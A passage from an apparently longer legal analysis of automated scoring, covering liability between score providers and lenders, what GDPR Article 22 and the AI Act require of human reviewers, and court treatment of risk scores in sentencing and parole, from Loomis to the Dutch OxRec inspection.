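The leasing agent in Windham was in a similar position. The CrimSAFE report included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant. The Second Circuit noted that the agent had not done so, but WinnResidential's settings prevented the agent from seeing the records. The court held this against the company, not the agent, and employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes. Elish's argument therefore applies more to who loses a job or a reputation than to who pays damages. The argument also suggests a reason to distrust a reviewer with no real power, because a company can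 point to that person when it denies responsibility.

The main objection to making score providers bear more of the liability is that score users would have less reason to check. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant €2,000, one file in 100 contains an error that a review would catch, and a review costs €12. A lender that has to pay the full damages avoids €20 in damages per file on average by reviewing, which is more than the review costs. If the score provider pays half, the lender avoids only €10 per file and stops reviewing.

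But the score provider might be able to prevent the same errors for €5 per file. It would then spend €5 to avoid €10 in damages, and the lender would have none of these errors to catch. So the objection is strongest for errors that only the lender can find cheaply, such as a low score for someone with large savings. It is weak for a badly chosen weight, which affects thousands of applicants and which a loan officer looking at one file is unlikely to notice.

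A fixed split handles both kinds of error badly. Making each company pay in full for the errors it could reasonably have prevented would be better, although a court would then have to establish what each could have known. Contracts can also undo the allocation. Chang points out that Workday already negotiates with its customers over who covers legal claims, and a large score provider may be able to pass the cost back to a small lender. That lender would have a strong reason to review its files, but its loan officers could still catch only the errors they can see from the score and the file.

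## What the law requires of a human reviewer

A loan refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if a loan officer's review of it is meaningful, which roughly means that she could have reached a different result and actually considered doing so. Regulators break this down into things a bank can check: the reviewer's authority and competence, the evidence and time she gets, whether she uses her judgement, and what record she leaves. The EU's AI Act separately requires that somebody be able to correct or stop the system itself.

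### Where the test comes from

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the regulation does not use the phrase "meaningful human involvement". The EU's data protection authorities explained what "solely" means in guidelines known as WP251, last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), restates them. A company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

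The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This provision has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. With Parliament's approval, the government can make regulations that settle whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case.

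The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not entirely automated if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would pass this test even if an officer could have opened the file but never did. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, so an opportunity to step in is probably not enough for a bank.

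The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted more detailed guidance. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
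- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

This guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gives winter 2026 as the publication date. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the code will probably not take effect until 2027.

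California's regulations on automated decision-making technology define human involvement as requiring a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. From January 2027, a business that makes significant decisions without such a reviewer must notify people beforehand and in many cases let them opt out. California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal law, so the definition will probably matter more to landlords and employers than to most lenders.

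The texts overlap a good deal. The last column gives the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which serve a different purpose.

| Element | WP251 | ICO draft | California | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To override the output or stop the system |
| Competence | Required | Training in logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret the output | Training, and an understanding of the system's limits |
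| Evidence | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Output and other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output |
| Time | Not mentioned | Review before the decision applies | Not mentioned | "Necessary support" |
| Use of judgement | Actual influence on the result | In every decision | Must analyse the information | Must be able to intervene |
| Record | Degree and stage of involvement | How the human took part | Not in the definition | System logs |

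### Authority to change the result

Suppose an online bank sends a loan officer every application that scores below its cut-off of 700, with a recommendation to refuse it. She gets 140 files in a seven-hour day, which leaves an average of three minutes for each. She can approve loans of up to €10,000 despite the score, but larger ones need her manager's consent. Her screen shows the score, the applicant's income and the amount requested, but bank statements are in another system. She clicks "approve" or "confirm refusal", and the software stores her name and the time.

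The officer has the authority to approve a loan of €8,000, but she can only refer a request for €15,000 to her manager. The two of them together probably have enough authority if managers consider such referrals properly, but if managers reject every referral unread, nobody who looked at the file could have changed the result.

Formal authority to override a system may also have little effect in practice. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the view the ICO took that year, that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Suppose the bank cuts the officer's bonus whenever a loan she approved goes bad. Every approval she gives is an override, because she sees only applicants below the cut-off. The bank never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid, so a needless refusal doesn't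 affect her bonus. This gives her a good reason to refuse loans she is allowed to approve. The bank could reduce this problem by judging her on whether her reasons were sound at the time.

### Competence and evidence

The officer needs to know roughly what goes into the score, what it leaves out and when it tends to mislead, but she doesn't need to be able to recalculate it. With SCHUFA's new score, for instance, she could learn in a few minutes that a recent move lowers the score and that savings don't count, which would help her pick out the files that deserve a closer look. If her training covered only which buttons to press, she lacks the required competence, though the bank could fix that cheaply. The problem is harder to fix when the score provider keeps the calculation secret, because the bank doesn't know enough about the score to train its staff.

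Portugal's data protection authority dealt with a similar problem in 2021, when a university wanted to use software to monitor online exams. The software scored how suspicious each student's behaviour looked, and lecturers would decide whether to act on the score. The authority objected that the lecturers had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might routinely confirm them. On this reasoning, an intelligent reviewer with full authority can still fall short if nobody has explained what the scores mean.

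The officer also needs evidence beyond the score. The applicant in the earlier example has 677 points and €40,000 in savings, but neither her score nor the officer's screen reflects the savings, so the officer could approve her but sees no reason to. An officer who can open the bank statements with a click has access to them, but one who has to request them from another department and wait two days has access only in theory and will rarely use it.

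The officer may also need the data behind the score. If the score reflects a default by another person with the same name, she can't tell that from the number 677. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which deals with reviews after a decision, advises companies to give the reviewer the original facts the system used, along with anything the affected person sends in. A reviewer who looks at the file before the refusal lacks the applicant's comments, because the applicant doesn't yet know there is anything to object to.

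### Time

None of these texts sets a minimum time per file. The need for time follows from the other elements, since the officer can't consider evidence she has no time to open.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, they often couldn't intervene effectively because of excessive workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. The example comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS (2025) concludes that adding a human reviewer does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use a reviewer to deflect accountability.

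If the loan officer needs two minutes for a quick look at the screen and twelve for a full assessment with bank statements, quick looks at all 140 files take 280 of her 420 minutes. Each full assessment takes ten minutes more than a quick look, so the remaining 140 minutes allow at most 14 full assessments a day. With *n* files, *T* minutes, *q* minutes for a quick look and *f* for a full assessment, the maximum number of full assessments is (*T* − *nq*) / (*f* − *q*). If she assessed every file fully, she could handle only 35 a day, and the bank would need four officers to cover all 140.

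Not every file needs twelve minutes. If an applicant has three open defaults and wants a loan whose instalments exceed her income, two minutes may be enough, so an average of three minutes doesn't prove that the officer is rubber-stamping. But at that average, if the other files take two minutes each, the officer can spend the full twelve on only one file in ten. If more than 14 files a day contain something worth checking, she can't give them all a full review.

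### Using judgement, and being able to show it

An officer can have authority, training, evidence and time and still routinely confirm refusals without assessing them. Organisations don't always notice when this happens. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO found that in practice they used the tools to make solely automated ones, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so the findings don't show how common this is among employers in general, but they make it hard to accept a company's own description of its process as evidence.

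None of the texts sets a rate at which the officer must override the score, and this seems right, because a good reviewer may often agree with a good score. In its 2019 position, the ICO combined two warning signs, that reviewers routinely agree with the system and that they can't demonstrate they genuinely assessed its output.

Suppose the officer approves 2 of her 140 applicants, so that she agrees with the system in 98.6 percent of cases. The bank has a reasonable defence if the other 138 files contain notes such as "instalments exceed what she has left each month", but not if they record only identical clicks, four seconds apart.

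The ICO draft advises companies to keep a record of how the human took part in each decision. WP251 recommends that a company's assessment of data protection risks include the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs. The officer's name and the time of her click show that she was present, but not that she considered the case. A better record would include which documents she opened and why she refused. Even that wouldn't prove she considered the case, since choosing "income too low" from a menu can become as automatic as clicking "confirm".

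### Every decision, before it takes effect

The bank might deal with the shortage of time by having the officer check 14 files thoroughly and letting the system refuse the other 126 without human review. Under the ICO draft, those 126 refusals would be solely automated decisions, because spot checks leave some people without any human involvement. The 14 thorough reviews wouldn't change this, because the test is whether a human was involved in the decision about each particular applicant.

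The officer also has to act while she can still change the result. If the system emails the refusal at nine and she opens the file at eleven, she is reviewing a decision that has already taken effect. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), the ICO takes a similar view of advertising and says that reviewing a campaign's results afterwards is not enough for meaningful oversight.

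The bank could argue instead that its managers made all these decisions when they set the cut-off at 700. The ICO draft accepts an argument like this for simple rules. A business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its system only applies the rule. But the draft treats the system as the decision-maker when a lettings platform analyses people's letting history and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent. Credit scoring is much closer to the lettings platform, because the bank can't apply its cut-off until a model has evaluated the applicant. Designing the model doesn't count as involvement either, since it happens long before anyone applies.

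### Uber's reviewers

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers because it suspected them of fraud. It argued that employees in a specialist risk team had made these decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person.

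The case depended heavily on what Uber could prove. The drivers could not find out what the risk team had looked at, so gaps in Uber's account counted against Uber. A bank that stores only names and click times would have a similar problem if a refused applicant sued.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automated decisions about drivers. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber's automated process suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The law firm and Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) both trace the fine to Article 22. Uber has appealed.

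The fine is almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, or nearly half of the maximum under the GDPR. It gives banks a strong reason to take Article 22 seriously, but it is less useful as a guide to how thorough a review must be because, according to Mills & Reeve, the suspensions were automatic. The 2023 ruling is more relevant to a bank whose staff look at the files, at least briefly.

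### Part of the decision, or able to correct the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its results, guard against automation bias, reject a result they think is wrong, and shut the system down. Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, and authority.

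The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The new date covers credit scoring and the high-risk systems used in criminal justice. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a bank can't wait until December 2027 to improve its reviews.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 generally requires a person to approve each decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a person can have. She is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but she can prevent, change or override the result.

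The officer acts as a gate if the bank holds every refusal until she clicks, and as a switch if the system sends all refusals at midnight unless she objects. She might do exactly the same work in both jobs. But if she goes home ill at noon, the remaining applicants wait for an answer if she is a gate and get their refusals at midnight if she is a switch.

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", and they say lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate. An officer who confirms 140 refusals without reading them is still in the loop, because the bank can't refuse anybody without her. But she has no influence on who gets refused, and she would fail under both WP251 and the ICO draft.

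It is less clear whether a switch that lets an officer stop an automated refusal can ever satisfy Article 22. An officer who studies a file and then lets the refusal take effect at midnight has arguably reviewed it, and the ICO's criteria seem to allow for this. But if the software logs only objections, the record won't show whether she studied the file or never opened it. A bank that wants to rely on her review should have her confirm each refusal and give a reason.

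A bank can meet one article's requirements and still fail the other's. Suppose a software fault deletes the dates when applicants moved into their homes, and thousands of them lose the points for their address. The officer sees low scores one at a time and has little reason to suspect a fault. A colleague who monitors the totals sees the refusal rate rise from 30 to 45 percent and stops the system. This is the kind of oversight that Article 14 is meant to ensure, but the colleague took no part in the individual refusals, so his work doesn't take them outside Article 22. The officer may have taken part in every refusal without being able to spot the fault or stop the system.

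The timing of the colleague's checks also matters. If he checks the logs once a week, he can only prevent later mistakes, because Monday's applicants have already received their letters. Baum and Laux add that one person may hold both roles, and that the organisation must then design the work accordingly. An officer who also monitors the totals would be checking a process that includes her own decisions.

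### A reviewer in name only

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts certain systems from the high-risk duties if they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work. A company might hope to qualify for this exemption by adding a reviewer. A score provider, for instance, could claim that its score only prepares the loan officer's decision.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification are open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Bauer reports that under these guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't in fact overturn the output. A credit-scoring system should stay in that class even if the reviewer can overturn its scores, because the Act's exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and credit scoring is profiling.

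Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that under the AI Act an authority can check that a bank appointed and trained a reviewer, but can't easily check whether she can override the system when it is wrong. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly criticizes both laws for paying too little attention to the quality of oversight, and argues for continuous assessment of whether human control works. The objection seems fair, since a training certificate is easy to produce and proves little. An authority could learn more by asking how many files the reviewer gets each day and reading some of her notes.

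### Reviewing everyone or reviewing on request

The bank can deal with the officer's workload in two ways. It can hire three more officers so that every file gets a full assessment, or it can accept that its refusals are solely automated and have the officer review only those that applicants challenge. The ICO draft calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention". The reviewer needs much the same authority, training and evidence for both.

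If one refused applicant in ten asks for a review, the officer has 14 files a day, which take her 168 minutes. These applicants would get a much better review than she could give in three minutes per file. The other 126 would get no review, and some of them may not ask because they assume the bank was right.

In the UK, the bank can generally choose the second option for ordinary loans, as long as it doesn't use sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about the automated decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. In the EU, the bank must first qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22. Mills & Reeve's main advice after the Uber fine is to keep a human available for people who feel an automated decision was unfair. A bank should do that anyway, but in the EU it still needs an exception even if it offers reviews afterwards.

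The ICO draft also advises companies to monitor the results of reviews on request, because reviewers who regularly change decisions after a challenge may have found a fault in the system. If the officer overturns 6 of the 14 refusals she reviews, the bank has good reason to look at the other 126. At the same rate it would overturn 54 of them, but the true number is probably lower, since people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review.

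## How courts treat risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole

American courts generally let a judge use a risk score at sentencing if the score only informs the decision and the judge remains free to depart from it. Appeal courts check the judge's independence mainly by reading the judge's reasons. Canada's Supreme Court has instead examined whether the prison service checked that its tools work for the people it uses them on. EU law restricts fully automated decisions in criminal justice and bans some predictions of crime.

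### Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known case on the doctrine is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but "read them in", which allows a judge to consider them in sentencing.

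The presentence report on Loomis included a COMPAS assessment, with high scores for pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that all three scores were factors in choosing the right sentence, including the pretrial score, although Loomis was no longer awaiting trial.

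The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's criminal history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He called Loomis "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that courts know very little about how COMPAS works, not even whether it compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

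### Three claims about due process

Due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated it in three ways.

Loomis first argued that a sentence must rest on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of COMPAS because Northpointe kept its method secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of a report the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct the answers and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores.

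He also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because it describes groups. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it thought that a judge who adds the score to other evidence knows more about the defendant. It expected judges to disregard scores that don't fit the defendant, and noted that the department expects its staff to disagree with an assessment in about 10 percent of cases.

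The third argument concerned gender. Because the method was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis thought it might count as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compares each person with others of the same gender. The court held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate. For example, if 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women reoffend, a tool that gives everyone a 30 percent risk underestimates the risk for men and overestimates it for women.

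Loomis replied that an accurate generalisation can still be unconstitutional. In 1976 the US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, even though the state had supporting statistics. That case was about equal protection, but Loomis had not brought such a claim. The Wisconsin judgment therefore doesn't settle whether a man may get a harsher sentence because men reoffend more often.

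### What a Wisconsin judge may do with COMPAS

The court upheld the sentence and set rules for future cases.

| A judge may use COMPAS to help | A judge may not use COMPAS |
|---|---|
| Divert low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative | To decide whether to imprison someone |
| Assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision | As the determinative factor in that assessment |
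| Set the conditions of probation and supervision | To decide how severe the sentence should be |

The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court set these limits because COMPAS estimates only the risk of reoffending and the need for treatment. A sentence also serves to punish and deter, and a high risk of reoffending doesn't show how much punishment someone deserves.

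The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. If a judge intends to imprison two men for similar burglaries, the rules allow the judge to give one of them probation instead because his score is low. The other man has a high score and goes to prison. The judge hasn't used his score to imprison him, but he would have received probation with a low one. In Loomis's case, the judge cited the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison.

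Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits. It should also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS uses a national comparison group, nobody has completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
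- its intended users were corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing judges

The court wanted the warnings to change as new research appeared. The warnings give a judge reasons to distrust a score, but don't help much in deciding how far to discount it. A judge who reads that some studies suggest racial bias still doesn't know whether to treat a particular defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 5.

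The research available in 2016 didn't settle whether COMPAS predicted reoffending accurately. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it did so there. A 2010 study found that its general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but its violence scale did not. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin said it was in no position to evaluate the science. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Over her objection, the court had also refused to let COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, file a brief explaining it.

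### Can a judge weigh a secret score?

Loomis could have checked the 21 answers and corrected the number of arrests if it was wrong, but he couldn't have known whether the correction would change his score. He also couldn't argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight, because he didn't know what weight it gave them.

The judge said the COMPAS scores had "reinforced" what the other factors suggested. Agreement between two sources is useful if they are independent. But the judge had already considered criminal history, and the court noted that the risk scores depend largely on it, according to Northpointe's own guide.

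Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 50 percent after reading his record, and knows that high scores are twice as common among people who reoffend as among those who don't. If the score is independent of the record, a high score should raise the estimate to 67 percent. If the score only summarises the record, the estimate should stay at 50. COMPAS is probably somewhere in between, since it also uses other information, such as drug use. A judge who can't see the weights has no good way to tell how much new information the score adds.

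People can use a measurement sensibly without understanding how it works, as most do with a thermometer. A judge could use a risk score the same way if good studies showed how often it was wrong for people like the defendant. Wisconsin had no such study in 2016, and even a good one wouldn't show the judge how much of the score repeated information already in the file.

An American court could also examine the COMPAS calculation in private, without making it public, as European courts can with a credit bureau's calculation. The court would probably need an expert to explain it.

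### Does an independent reason prove independent judgement?

The Wisconsin court concluded that the score had not determined the sentence. The transcript showed that the judge had discussed the seriousness of the offence, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

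This shows that the sentence would have been lawful without the score, but not that the judge would have chosen it. A serious crime and a long record could have justified either four or six years in prison. If the judge had chosen six years instead of four because of the score, he could still have cited the crime and the record as valid reasons.

The judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score addresses the right question, but he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he had seen the score before choosing it. He may have been right, but he had no way to check. A provisional sentence written down before he opened the COMPAS report would have been much better evidence. Without one, the doubt counted against Loomis, because a defendant in Wisconsin must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor.

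Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Considering a score means weighing it along with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. The distinction makes sense, but an appeal court will struggle to apply it to a transcript, because a judge who says "the risk assessment also suggests a high risk" could be doing either.

Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. This explanation would give an appeal court more to examine than a list of other factors would, but it would be less useful if judges copied the same paragraph into every judgment.

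### Explaining a departure at a bail hearing

In New Jersey, judges receive the Public Safety Assessment. If a judge's release order contradicts the assessment's recommendation, the statute requires the judge to explain why in the order. It doesn't require that explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation.

A New Jersey judge can reject the recommendation, as the court in the Rodgers suit pointed out, but doing so takes more work than accepting it and leaves a written record that critics can quote if the defendant commits a crime. Wisconsin judges are also formally free to depart from the score, but the state's rule creates the opposite incentive, because a judge who agrees with COMPAS has to find other support for the decision.

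### Malenchik and the length of a sentence

The Wisconsin court drew on the Indiana Supreme Court's judgment in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He received a six-year sentence, with two years suspended. One assessment, the LSI-R, scored him at 41 points, in its high-risk category. Another, the SASSI, indicated that he was probably dependent on alcohol or drugs. The trial judge mentioned both results twice.

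The Indiana court held that such assessments "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. It upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it, including Malenchik's criminal record, his dishonesty and earlier attempts to revoke his probation.

The trial judge called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI" and then went straight on to what needed to be done about it. Because the transcript lacks punctuation, the court couldn't tell whether he was citing the scores as evidence of the risk or as a basis for the treatment plan. The difference matters under the Indiana rule, which the Wisconsin judgment quotes. A judge may not use a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or to set the total length of a sentence, but may use it to decide how the person serves that sentence.

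A judge may also ignore the score. In a companion case summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), the court found nothing wrong with a trial judge's decision to disregard an LSI-R result.

The distinction between the length of a sentence and how someone serves it is less clear than it sounds. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year sentence instead of three, the sentence is still six years, but the person may spend another year in prison. Risk scores can also come up in connection with a defendant's character, which was an issue in the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *Andrew Rashawn Crossley v. State of Indiana* (2026). A score that counts as evidence of bad character could affect the length of a sentence even if it isn't itself an aggravating circumstance.

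An LSI-R score already includes human judgement when it reaches the judge. The probation officer who fills in the form has to rate things like family relationships and attitudes, for instance by choosing between "some room for improvement" and "need for improvement". A judge who gives great weight to the 41 points is therefore partly relying on the officer's impressions.

### Ewert and the duty to check a tool

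In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada mainly considered whether the prison service had taken enough care to ensure that its assessment tools were accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five of the tools the prison service had used to assess him for psychopathy and for the risk of violent or sexual reoffending, because their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

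Ewert had waived all his parole hearings, so no parole board had refused him because of a score. But the trial judge found that his scores were one factor in whether the prison service recommended parole, what security level it gave him and whether it let him leave prison temporarily under escort.

The law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The service had known since 2000 about concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research to find out. Ewert filed his first complaint about the tools in April 2000, according to Matychuk on the Canadian legal blog ABlawg.

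Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools probably had some cultural bias but couldn't say whether it was slight or severe. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to produce false results. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two, holding that the service had broken its duty by continuing to use the tools without checking them, when research would have been feasible.

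This is an important change in who has to test the tools. To check one, a researcher might count how many of 1,000 Indigenous prisoners with an estimated risk of 40 percent reoffended after release. If only 250 did, the tool overestimated their risk. The prison service has the records for such a study, and a prisoner does not. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, the service could have defended its tools by citing the lack of evidence against them, even though it had never looked for any.

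The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate records. On their reading, the service would have complied by correctly recording a score of 7, even if nobody knew what a 7 meant for an Indigenous prisoner. They believed Ewert should challenge the use of the score through a grievance and judicial review.

Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken its duty, but the Court rejected his constitutional claims because he hadn't shown that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, a summary for the public, says that prison authorities must show that their tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The judgment is more cautious and requires the service to take all reasonable steps, but not every possible step.

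The judgment also applies a Canadian statute, so Loomis couldn't have relied on it in Wisconsin. But both courts faced tools that nobody had properly checked for the people being scored. The Wisconsin court required a warning, while the Canadian court held that the institution should have looked into the problem. The Canadian approach seems better, because a judge can do little about a missing study at a sentencing hearing. It also means that an institution can't excuse using an unchecked tool by having a person make the final decision.

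### Human review in European criminal justice

When police, prosecutors, criminal courts or prisons in the EU process personal data to deal with crime, the Law Enforcement Directive generally applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires national law to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 11 makes no exception for consent, probably because a prisoner is rarely in a position to refuse.

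Article 11 also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A judge who reads the file and hears the defence isn't making a solely automated decision. One might argue that the score becomes the decision if the judge draws strongly on it, as in SCHUFA. The two articles are worded similarly, but the court in SCHUFA interpreted only the GDPR.

The Court of Justice described human review in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. The case concerned a directive that requires airlines to send passenger data to the authorities. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that officials must review every match individually, by non-automated means, before passing it on. According to figures cited in the judgment, such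 reviews in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six matches were wrong.

The reviewers need clear rules and objective criteria, and they must document what they did. If their conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities must prefer the human review. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human involvement. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain a match, which could leave the passenger without an effective way to challenge it in court.

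This standard is stricter than Wisconsin's, where the judge has to be free to depart from the score and to give other reasons. But the Court of Justice was interpreting rules on passenger data, which expressly require individual review, so its judgment doesn't directly govern sentencing. The court's concern about software that nobody can explain would still make a secret sentencing score harder to defend in Europe.

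### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. For example, police may not use an AI system to predict which residents will commit burglary from their ages, incomes and addresses alone.

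The ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. For example, detectives who have footage of a suspect leaving a burgled house may use AI to help assess his involvement.

That exception doesn't fit parole very well, because a parole board assesses the risk of a future crime, not involvement in a past one. The word "solely" is more helpful to the board. The Act lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling as high-risk systems, which implies that they can be lawful. Much then depends on what else goes into the assessment and whether staff really use it.

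### The Dutch inspection of OxRec

The Dutch probation service advises courts and prosecutors on suspects and offenders, and has used a risk tool called OxRec since 2018. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found that OxRec had never worked as intended. The software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people who were not, so it underestimated the risk for the first group and overestimated it for the second. It also gave drug problems the wrong weight and treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained.

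The inspectorate ran simulations to compare the faulty results with correct ones. For general reoffending, about 21 percent fell into the wrong category, 14 percent too low and 7 percent too high. For violent reoffending, the share was about 6 percent. The simulations covered all possible combinations of answers, so the share among real defendants may have been different. If it was also 21 percent, the error affected about 9,000 of the 43,500 assessments the service carried out each year.

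Correcting the software wouldn't solve every problem. OxRec's developers built it with data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also uses it for people who have never been to prison. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in a Dutch study. The service also redefined 11 of the 13 variables, for example by counting voluntary work as employment. The software treats everyone as having no severe mental disorder, and staff can't enter one even when they know about it.

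Publishing a formula makes it possible to check a score, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. OxRec's formula is public, unlike that of COMPAS, and the inspectorate used it to find the wrong weight. By then, the faults had been in the software for about seven years.

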